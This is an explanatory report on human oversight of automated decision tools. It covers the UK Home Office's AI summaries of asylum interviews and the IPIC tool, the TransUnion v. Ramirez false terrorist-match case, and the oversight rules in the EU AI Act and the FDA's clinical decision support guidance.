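Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, according to the ministry's replies to freedom of information requests, cited in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). Specialists then reviewed 56 of the failed or flagged summaries a second time, and 30 failed again (15% of the original 203).

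In Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group points out that both rates are well above the pilot's 9%. But the two checks used different standards. In the pilot, specialists could remove a summary because information was missing. Under the current marking form, a summary fails only if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for factual consistency. The form's five criteria include whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor score on that one can't make it fail.

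A summary that never mentioned the sister could therefore pass, unless the specialist judged it not useful. The share of summaries with serious omissions could be higher than the failure rate. Some of the failures may also have been accurate summaries that were too vague to be useful.

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked only about 0.3% of summaries. This assumes that the tool summarised around 70,000 cases in four months, but the Home Office hasn't published the real number. If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first review was probably between 17% and 28%, however many summaries the tool produced. The low coverage matters more for claimants than for this estimate, because the specialists checked hardly any of their summaries. The 203 summaries are also too few to compare different languages or nationalities.

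Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 10,000 summaries, a failure rate of 15% would mean about 1,500 faulty ones. Caseworkers may have spotted other mistakes but ignored the summary and carried on with the transcript instead of reporting them. The Home Office therefore can't work out from the reports how many errors caseworkers catch.

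Working conditions may limit how many errors decision-makers catch. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the chief inspector's report on work in the second half of 2025, found that the core units had missed their quality targets for over two years and that managers had concentrated on productivity. Turnover among decision-makers was 42.2% a year, and those who left had typically spent about 11 months in the job, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. These problems began before the full rollout, so the tool didn't cause them. But new staff under pressure to work quickly may be more likely to rely on a summary, just as inexperienced radiologists were more easily misled by wrong suggestions.

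It's also unclear whether the time saved in the pilot has led to faster decisions. Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. Staffing or caseload changes could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down.

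### The human in the loop

The government's main defence is that a person makes every decision. Norris told Parliament that the tool follows the "Human in the Loop" principle, so caseworkers can't use it to decide a claim and must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding. He added that quality checks cover whether caseworkers considered every document. In October a Home Office spokesperson said its asylum tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims."

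Illingworth argues that the time saving undermines this defence. The 23 minutes were saved on reviewing transcripts, so in his view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. His suspicion is reasonable, but someone who already knows the outline of a case may also read the transcript faster without skipping anything. The pilot's time logs can't show which explanation is right.

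In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that having a person sign off the decision doesn't help if the tool has already shaped what that person sees. They say caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript, so the quality of oversight depends on the individual caseworker. This is compatible with what Norris said, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing it with the summary.

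In March 2026, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion that it had commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out its main arguments, which also cover the Asylum Policy Search tool, a second program that summarises information about claimants' home countries:

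- Caseworkers must consider all relevant evidence, and those who rely on summaries may overlook some of it.
- An inaccurate summary could lead to a decision based on a serious factual error, particularly as no safeguard requires caseworkers to check it against the original.
- The Home Office has a duty to make proper inquiries before using the tools, including into their accuracy, their risk of bias and whether a method without AI could save as much time.
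- Fairness requires the Home Office to tell claimants that it is using AI and give them the summary.

The barristers consider the failure to tell claimants "likely to be unlawful". A statement from Jackson's chambers, Doughty Street Chambers, makes a more cautious claim about the use of the tools as a whole in its title, *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*. A campaign group commissioned the barristers' opinion, and a judge might disagree with it.

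Showing claimants the summary would also be a direct way to find omissions, because they know what they said. Claimants can already correct the record of their interview, but they can't see the summary. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell them it has used AI. Many claimants would need a translation, and some might try to add facts they hadn't mentioned before. But the caseworker could settle any dispute by checking the transcript.

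### A tool that recommends immigration action

The Home Office has used the other tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), since 2019–2020, according to Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns*. It picks out people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action, as the campaign group Privacy International explains in *Automating the hostile environment*. The group spent a year making freedom of information requests to get documents about the tool.

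Campaigners and newspapers describe IPIC as AI, but the Home Office says that it is "not trained". According to the ministry, IPIC uses business rules to include or exclude cases based on set conditions, and lists the results in order of priority. An official then accepts or rejects each recommendation. The official has to judge whether it suits the person's circumstances, regardless of whether it comes from fixed rules or a language model.

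Accepting a recommendation reportedly takes less work than rejecting one. The Electronic Immigration Network, drawing on the Guardian's reporting of training documents obtained by Privacy International, says officials must write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons when they reject a recommendation, but don't have to explain accepting one. Eastern Eye reports that critics are concerned officials may "rubberstamp" the software's recommendations.

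Outsiders can't fully examine the rules behind the recommendations. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information, ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the rules to protect immigration controls (ICO, 2024).

The Home Office said in its evidence for that case, quoted by the ICO, that IPIC only makes recommendations and that the department sets no targets for how many of them officials accept or reject. This answers the concern that managers push officials to accept recommendations, but not the concern about unequal effort. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and another tool. The group's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* argues that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review.

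Asking officials to explain why they rejected a recommendation can reveal a faulty rule and discourage arbitrary decisions. But in the experiment on emissions figures, people marked fewer values as wrong when they had to type a correction, and officials with many cases to get through may likewise reject fewer recommendations if they have to explain each rejection. One solution would be to ask for a short reason, naming a fact from the person's file, whether the official accepts or rejects the recommendation. If that took too long, the software could ask for a reason for every rejection and a random tenth of acceptances, though accepting would still usually be less work.

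### What an override rate can show

The Home Office could calculate an override rate, the share of IPIC's recommendations that officials reject. Like the acceptance rate, it depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as on how carefully officials check:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × detection rate) + (share that are right × false-correction rate)

Imagine three offices that each receive 1,000 recommendations and reject 40 of them, giving each an override rate of 4%.

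| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful officials | 40 | 38 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor tool, officials who usually defer to it | 200 | 38 | 2 | 162 |
| Accurate tool, officials who reject at random | 40 | 2 | 38 | 38 |

The 4% rate could mean that the tool is accurate or that officials defer to the software, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

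Comparing officials with one another is more informative, provided that they receive similar cases. If the average override rate is 4%, an official who judges cases like everyone else has about a 13% chance of rejecting none of the first 50, so doing that is weak evidence of a problem. The chance of rejecting none of 200 is about 1 in 3,500, so doing that would justify a closer look at the official's work. But this comparison can't detect a habit that the whole office shares. Managers could also track the override rate after a change to the rules makes the recommendations worse. If the rate stays the same, officials probably aren't checking very carefully.

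As with extracted data, someone also has to review a sample of the accepted cases without first seeing the recommendation. Suppose officials accept 960 of 1,000 recommendations, and a review of 240 accepted cases, chosen at random, finds 12 that they should have rejected. That is 5% of the sample, or about 48 of the 960. If a review of the 40 rejections finds that 32 were justified, the estimated detection rate is:

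32 ÷ (32 + 48) = 40%

This estimate is rough because the sample has only 12 errors, so the true rate could be from about 28% to 53%. Some cases will also depend on judgement, so a second reviewer should look at the disagreements.

Planting errors would measure more directly how often officials catch them. The agency could add recommendations that the person's file clearly rules out and, if officials accept any, withdraw them before anyone acts on them. About 90 planted errors would be enough to estimate the detection rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. For interview summaries, planting errors in closed cases would be safer. The agency should measure false statements and omissions separately there, because caseworkers might catch most wrong dates but miss most omissions, and a combined score would hide the difference.

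## False terrorist-list matches in credit reports: correction by the person described

US credit law lets people request the file a credit bureau keeps on them, dispute anything in it and make the bureau investigate, whereas asylum claimants in the UK can't see the AI summary of their own interview. *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 US Supreme Court case, shows how this process failed for people whom a credit bureau had wrongly linked to suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The software was a simple name search rather than a language model, but it made a relationship inference by treating two records as describing one person.

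### A match on two names

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. After they agreed on terms, the dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman told Ramirez that Nissan wouldn't sell to him because he was on "a terrorist list". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sets out these facts in *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020).

The credit report came from TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, which sell lenders reports on people's borrowing. The first page carried an alert that the customer's name matched one in the database of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that lists people with whom American businesses may not deal. Businesses that break this rule can face harsh fines, so in 2002 TransUnion began selling the alerts as an add-on to its reports. It charged extra whenever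 it reported a match, according to trial counsel cited in Plaintiff Magazine.

Another company, Accuity, supplied the software, which compared only first and last names. Plaintiff Magazine reports that the dealer had submitted Ramirez's full name, date of birth, Social Security number and address. For other records, such as tax liens and bankruptcies, TransUnion used at least one identifier besides the name.

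The report named two people on the list as matches for Ramirez, and gave enough detail to rule both of them out.

| | Credit file | First listed person | Second listed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | Sergio | Sergio | Sergio |
| Middle name | L. | Humberto | Alberto |
| Surname | Ramirez | Ramirez Aguirre | Cedula Ramirez Rivera |
| Born | 1976 | 22 November 1951 | 14 January, 1960s |

"Cedula" is also the Spanish word for an identity card, so it may have slipped into the second man's name from another field.

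The salesman refused to check further, and Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name. The dealership had little reason to look at the birth dates, because it could be fined for selling to a listed person but would lose at most one sale by turning away the wrong man.

### Why almost every name match is false

Very few people are on a sanctions list, but many share a name with someone who is, so even a low error rate produces far more false matches than true ones.

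TransUnion's software at first counted similar names, such as "Cortez" and "Cortes", as matches. After the company began requiring identical names, its false-positive rate fell from about 5% to about 0.5%, according to the Ninth Circuit. The court didn't define the rate, which is presumably the share of innocent people the software flagged.

Suppose lenders check a million people, 10 of whom really are on the list, and the software flags all 10. At a rate of 0.5%, it also flags about 5,000 others:

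chance that a match is right = 10 ÷ (10 + 5,000) ≈ 0.2%

Matching on date of birth as well as name would reduce the 5,000 false matches to 0.25 on average. This assumes that adult customers' birth dates are spread evenly over 55 years, or about 20,000 dates, so about one in 20,000 people with a listed person's name would also share that person's birth date.

| Rule for a match | Listed people flagged | Others flagged | Chance a match is right |
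|---|---|---|---|
| Similar name | 10 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| Identical name | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Identical name, birth year within two years | 10 | 455 | 2% |
| Identical name and full date of birth | 10 | 0.25 | 98% |

For half of the matches made on names alone to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.001%, which is 500 times lower than TransUnion's improved rate. The figure of 10 in a million may also be too high, since TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its matches was correct.

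Even a birth date may not be enough to identify someone with a common name. *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, cites an estimate that more than 25,000 people in the United States are named Maria Garcia. If one woman of that name were on the list, about 1.25 others would share her exact birth date, so a match on both would be wrong more often than right. The software would need a third identifier, such as a middle name or place of birth.

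Hispanic customers are also more likely to be falsely matched, because they are more likely than non-Hispanic white customers to share a name with someone else. According to the same opinion, 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, while it takes 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population.

Software that requires an exact birth date would miss a listed person whose date is wrong in either record. A more cautious rule could discard matches whose birth years are far apart and send a human reviewer those that differ by a year or two. That rule would have discarded both entries that matched Ramirez.

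### How the correction process broke down

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 sets out several steps by which people can correct a credit report.

| Step | What the Act requires | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | On request, the bureau gives people all the information in their file, with a summary of their rights | TransUnion left the alert out of the report it sent Ramirez |
| Dispute | The person tells the bureau what is wrong | A separate letter about the match didn't explain how to dispute it |
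| Reinvestigation | The bureau checks the item, normally within 30 days, and deletes it if it is wrong or impossible to verify | In an earlier case, TransUnion refused to investigate |
| Notice to recipients | If the person asks, the bureau tells recent recipients that it has deleted the item | A notice would have reached the dealer only after it had refused the sale |

Ramirez first phoned the Treasury, which told him to contact TransUnion. TransUnion's staff repeatedly told him that his report contained no alert. He asked for a copy of the report. The copy he received came with instructions for disputing an item but didn't mention OFAC, so he thought the company might have fixed the problem. In a letter dated the next day, TransUnion informed him, "as a courtesy", that his name was a potential match, but didn't explain how to dispute it.

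Ramirez cancelled a family holiday abroad. He eventually consulted a lawyer and wrote to TransUnion, which removed the alert from his file but went on matching other people by name alone until 2013.

TransUnion already knew about the problem. Sandra Cortez had sued it in 2005 after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. The company argued that the alert wasn't part of her file, because Accuity stored the list in a separate database. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected this argument in 2010 and suggested comparing birth dates. Treasury officials also wrote to the company that year, complaining that its product lacked "rudimentary checks".

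Cortez's case matters for any system that infers links only when a customer requests a report, because the company may have no stored record of the link to disclose. To give the person described a fair chance to dispute the link, the company has to save what it showed the customer and show that person the same information.

### Who could sue

Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone who had asked TransUnion for their file between January and July 2011 and received a similar pair of mailings. The class had 8,185 members, including him. It excluded people who never asked for their file, so more people probably had false matches. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 class members (23%) to potential lenders during those months, and none on the other 6,332.

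The jury found that TransUnion had wilfully failed to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, to disclose the whole file and to provide the summary of rights. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in total. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, which lowered the total to about $40 million.

TransUnion then argued in the Supreme Court that most of the class had no right to sue. According to the transcript of the argument in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, its lawyer, Paul Clement, said many members would get their first inkling of an injury when a cheque arrived.

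The Court largely agreed, by five votes to four. To sue in federal court, people need standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. As Howe explains in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*, the majority held that the 1,853 people whose reports went to businesses had suffered such an injury. The other 6,332 hadn't, because wrong information in a company's internal files isn't enough. On the two claims about the mailings, only Ramirez had standing, because nobody else had shown that they had opened the envelopes.

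Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by three colleagues, argued that courts have long let people sue when someone violates a right that belongs to them personally. Congress had given consumers such rights against credit bureaus, and TransUnion had violated them. He called its misconduct "exactly the sort of thing that has long merited legal redress" (Barker, 2021, *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*). Justice Elena Kagan accepted that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, but she did not think the risk that TransUnion would sell these reports was speculative, because selling credit reports is its business.

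The numbers somewhat support Kagan's argument. Lenders received reports on nearly a quarter of the class in under seven months. If that rate had continued, and everyone was equally likely to apply for credit, lenders would have received reports on half of the class within about a year and a half.

The majority assumed that TransUnion's procedures were inadequate and decided only who could claim damages for them, so the ruling didn't approve name-only matching. Later in 2021 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court. The decision still weakens the financial pressure on companies to correct a false link before anyone else sees it, which is when a correction would help most.

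### Rectifying an inferred link in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a broader right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, one that isn't limited to credit bureaus. While an organisation checks a disputed item, the person can generally stop it from using that item. The organisation must also send any correction to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Under US credit law, the person has to ask for recipients to be notified.

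A recorded fact, such as a year of birth, is usually easy to settle with a passport. But the company can defend an inferred link by claiming that it reported only a resemblance, and Ramirez's name did resemble two on the list. Under guidance from EU data protection authorities, the right to rectification covers a profile or score as well as the facts used to produce it, but people still need a way to show that the conclusion is inaccurate.

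The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, that the accuracy of data depends on why it was collected. A candidate can't use the right to rectification to change a wrong answer, because the answer accurately records what he knew on the day. But the data would be inaccurate if the examiners had mixed up the scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to him.

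A false terrorist match is the same kind of mix-up. The alert was meant to help a lender decide whether it could legally deal with this customer. By the court's reasoning, a similarly spelled name wouldn't make the alert accurate for that purpose.

The court applied the purpose test again in March 2025, in *Deldits*. Hungary's asylum authority had recorded a transgender refugee as female and refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The court held that the authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence that the entry was inaccurate, but couldn't require proof of surgery. For a false match, a date of birth should often be sufficient evidence.

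Predictions are harder to correct. If a company predicts that someone will probably miss a loan payment next year, no document can yet disprove it. The person may be able to correct only the facts behind the prediction.

### What the alert should have shown

Ramirez's case should not have reached a salesman, because software could have compared the birth years and discarded both matches. When software can't rule out a match, the screen should show the two records side by side and make the differences as prominent as the similarities. Seeing the alternatives in VArify helped a food scientist correct a wrong entity mapping, but a salesman needs a simpler display.

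The label also has to describe the evidence. TransUnion changed its wording from "match" to "potential match" in November 2010, although Ramirez's report three months later still had the old wording. At odds of about 1 in 500, "potential" is true but gives the lender very little information. The Supreme Court's majority also thought that calling someone a potential terrorist did much the same kind of harm as calling them a terrorist. A better label for Ramirez would have been "Same first and last name as a listed person; birth year differs by 25 years."

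The screen should also label missing information. Suppose a tenth of the 5,000 false name matches involve list entries without a birth date, and one of the 10 listed people has such an entry. Adding birth dates to the search would not help separate that one correct match from the 500 false ones. These matches should look different from matches on both name and date.

The customer should see the comparison before the lender acts on it. OFAC's list is public, so this wouldn't reveal a secret, and the dealer could have asked for a driving licence before refusing the sale. A listed person might show a false licence, so a match on several fields should still go to someone trained to investigate it. The system also has to make one organisation responsible for resolving the match. The dealer and the Treasury both sent Ramirez to TransUnion, but TransUnion said in its letter that verification was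 the lender's job.

The letters could have been useful for the 6,332 people whose reports hadn't gone to lenders during the class period. If TransUnion had included the comparison and a reply form, many could have corrected the match before it harmed them. The company would then need to save the correction so that the next search didn't produce the same match.

### Name-only matching since the case

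Regulators had acted against similar practices before the Supreme Court's decision. In 2014 a background-screening company settled allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had matched job applicants to a sex-offender registry by name alone. In 2019 another company settled with the CFPB over procedures that let it match criminal records to people by name and either birth date or address. Under a settlement with state attorneys general, the three big credit bureaus began in July 2017 to require that public records include a name, an address, and a Social Security number or date of birth.

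The CFPB's opinion of November 2021 applied to all consumer reporting companies, including those that screen tenants and job applicants. The CFPB said that matching by name alone violates the Act's requirement of "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". It added that companies may often need several identifiers besides the name, and can't simply pass on name-only data from another supplier.

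The CFPB withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The CFPB (2025) argued that its guidance had in many cases gone beyond the law and imposed burdens without the usual rulemaking process. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary of the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB didn't question the conclusions of any particular document. The Act's accuracy requirement and the Third Circuit's decision in Cortez's case are still in force.

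Senator Raphael Warnock proposed a resolution to reverse the withdrawal, but the Senate refused by voice vote to take it up, according to the We Vote Project's *Summary of SJRES 140*. The last action was on 13 May 2026, according to Congress Docket's *S.J.Res. 140* (2026). The Senate Banking Committee's fact sheet supporting the resolution, *Support S.J.Res. 140 to Stop Consumers from Being Denied a Job*, says that the three big bureaus no longer match by name alone but that some tenant and background screeners still do.

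The FTC still enforces the accuracy requirement against tenant screeners. In July 2026 it announced a $2.25 million settlement with RentGrow (FTC, 2026). The settlement still needed a judge's approval, according to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *FTC Settlement Puts Tenant-Screening Accuracy in Focus*. The FTC alleged, among other things, that RentGrow's reports contained duplicate records, which can make one eviction case look like two.

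## What the law requires: the EU AI Act and the US rule on clinical decision support

Credit law lets people challenge a false link after a company has made it. The European Union's AI Act instead requires makers of certain AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. A US law exempts some medical software from regulation if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations.

### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

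The AI Act became law in 2024 and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. It divides those duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For example, a company that sells software for screening CVs is a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

Under Article 13, providers must make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, how the provider measured this, and which foreseeable circumstances could affect its accuracy (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*).

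A deployer could use the stated accuracy to check its own reviewers. Suppose the provider states in the instructions that 95% of extracted values are right, and reviewers change only 10 of 1,000. About 50 values should be wrong, so the reviewers caught at most 10 of them, or about 20%. This assumes the program is as accurate on the deployer's documents as it was in the provider's tests.

Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems, including their screens, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

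- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

Article 14 only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew that their aid could give wrong instructions, yet they followed about 65% of the wrong ones. A provider could therefore meet this duty with a warning that makes little difference. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the Act uses "automation bias" to mean trusting AI output too much. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite problem, in which reviewers reject correct values.

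Article 14 gives overseers the power to override an output but doesn't explicitly let them correct one. In the invented company notice, a clerk might be able to reject the claim that Andrés Reyes owns Tern Fuels but not to separate his record from Ana's. That clerk would still have the power the article describes.

The article also doesn't explicitly require reviewers to see the source passage. A regulator might decide that nobody can interpret an extracted value correctly without it. But a provider could argue that interpreting an output means understanding what a score or label stands for, which doesn't require seeing the evidence.

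Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system in one of the Act's listed areas helps make decisions about people, the deployer generally has to tell them so. The Act doesn't bind the UK Home Office, which doesn't specifically tell asylum claimants that it has used AI.

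Deployers can still organise their own staff and resources, and the article sets no minimum time per case. "Necessary support" could include enough time to check the evidence, but the Act doesn't specify this.

### Two people for each biometric match

The Act adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

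If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss a false match 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same ones, 20% will get through, as with one person. The true figure is probably in between, because both people see the same image and suggested name. In Skitka's experiment, working in pairs made no detectable difference, though those students shared the task rather than checking separately. The Act doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's decision.

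The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove the protection from people who could be arrested or refused entry at the border because of a false match.

### Which tools count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. Or it may be intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and asylum, and essential services such as credit.

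Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they pose no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons, register the system and show authorities that documentation if they ask.

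A system with a listed use is never exempt if it profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection law, where it means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

Suppose Andrés Reyes applies to a bank for a personal loan. A program copies his employer's name and monthly salary from his payslip into a form, and a loan officer assesses the application. Evaluating a person's creditworthiness is a listed use. But the law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cite turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, so the program's provider could probably claim an exemption.

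A second program searches company records and wrongly matches Andrés to Ana, the owner of Tern Fuels. It infers that his income depends on one large customer and marks him as a higher credit risk. The program uses personal data to evaluate his economic situation, so it is profiling him and can't be exempt.

If the bank combines the programs so that the payslip figure feeds into the risk rating, the first program loses its exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat connected components as one system, to stop providers avoiding the rules by splitting software into parts. A procedural component linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs that materially influence individual cases. A lot of extraction software could therefore lose the exemption, because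 organisations often extract data for another program to use.

An exempt program can still cause harm. If the payslip reader recorded a salary of €4,000 as €400, Andrés could lose the loan even though a person made the decision.

Software that infers relationships isn't always high-risk either. Under the draft guidelines, software that assesses only companies' creditworthiness falls outside the listed use. If a bank used a program to look for links between Marlow Freight's directors and suppliers before lending to the company, the program wouldn't be high-risk on that ground, even if it wrongly named Andrés as a supplier's owner.

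Adding a human reviewer doesn't lower a system's risk class. Under the draft guidelines, the class depends on the system's intended purpose, and human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

### A later start date

Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them.

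| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says that the core requirements haven't changed. The Commission's updated text shows no amendments to Article 14.

The classification guidelines are late too. The Act required the Commission to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not release a draft for consultation until May. They were still a draft in late July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so the classification of the bank's two programs could change. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, lists further guidance to come on risk and quality management.

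European standards bodies are also writing technical standards for the Act, and delays in that work were one reason for the postponement. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A standard could therefore give "effectively" in Article 14 a measurable meaning, such as performance on a test with planted errors.

### The US test for clinical software

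The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software has to meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from medical equipment.
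2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations.

Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the full fourth criterion, which adds that the software must not be intended for professionals to rely primarily on its recommendations when they diagnose or treat a patient. A program that suggests ratings for mammograms would fail the first criterion, however well it explained its ratings, but one that reads a doctor's notes and recommends a drug could meet all four.

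The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. It replaced that version on 29 January, according to the preamble to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Much of the legal commentary is about the 6 January version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued that version without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They add that the document never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

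CITI Program, a training organisation, summarises what the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include, in plain language:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the data it needs, where they come from and how good they must be
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, on which data, and with what results and known limitations
- for each recommendation, the facts about the patient that it used and any missing or unusual data.

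Suppose a program recommends a new blood pressure drug. It could show the doctor the patient's readings, the treatment guideline it followed, and a note that it found no recent kidney test. The doctor could then order the test before prescribing. But the program can only report missing data that its developers programmed it to look for. If it missed a sentence about an earlier bad reaction to the drug, the doctor might see no sign of that reaction.

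### Time pressure and single recommendations

Commentators disagree about how the January revision treats time pressure and automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* says that the FDA removed its discussion of both, which would let more software escape regulation. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) says that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, so its overall approach hasn't changed.

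Covington's reading seems better. An analysis in National Law Review also finds that the FDA will now consider both time pressure and how automated the software is under the fourth criterion. CITI Program reports that software for urgent, critical decisions generally fails this criterion because clinicians don't have time to review the basis for its recommendations, and that the FDA still warns about automation bias, especially in urgent settings. JD Supra appears to have described only the change to the third criterion.

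The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington notes. A warning that a patient may be having a stroke presumably qualifies, but advice for a doctor with ten minutes per appointment is harder to classify.

More time may not be enough for reviewers to catch the AI's errors. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had about 12 minutes per case, and those who received some wrong recommendations still did considerably worse than the rest.

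The FDA also relaxed its reading of the third criterion to allow software that gives a single recommendation in some cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. This avoids showing options that no doctor would choose. But if the software is wrong about the case, the doctor sees no alternatives, which could make anchoring worse.

### Where the two laws differ

The European law makes human oversight a duty for high-risk systems, while the US law makes reviewability a way to escape regulation.

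| | EU AI Act | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding a reviewer | None by itself, since purpose decides the risk class | Helps software escape device regulation, if the reviewer can check the basis |
| What the reviewer must be able to do | Interpret, override and stop the system | Review the basis for a recommendation |
| Automation bias | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it | A reason for caution, especially about urgent decisions |
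| Required detection rate | None | None |

The US rule gives developers a financial reason to show their evidence, and it describes verification more directly than Article 14 does. It also relies heavily on the clinician. Software that qualifies doesn't go through FDA review as a device, so the clinician may be the first person outside the company to check its advice. In the EU, high-risk systems must also meet requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management, so the reviewer isn't the only safeguard.

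Both laws concern the opportunity to catch errors, but neither requires proof that anyone does. In the CSIRO experiment, people caught about twice as many errors with passages from the source as with AI explanations. A provider could argue that either display meets Article 14. The US wording seems to favour the passages, since a paragraph from the source is closer to the basis of an answer than an explanation written afterwards. But the US test depends on what the developer intends the display to do, so software could qualify even if most clinicians never opened the evidence.

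### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the case against relying on such rules. It examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, so the policies make faulty tools look safe and let agencies and vendors blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

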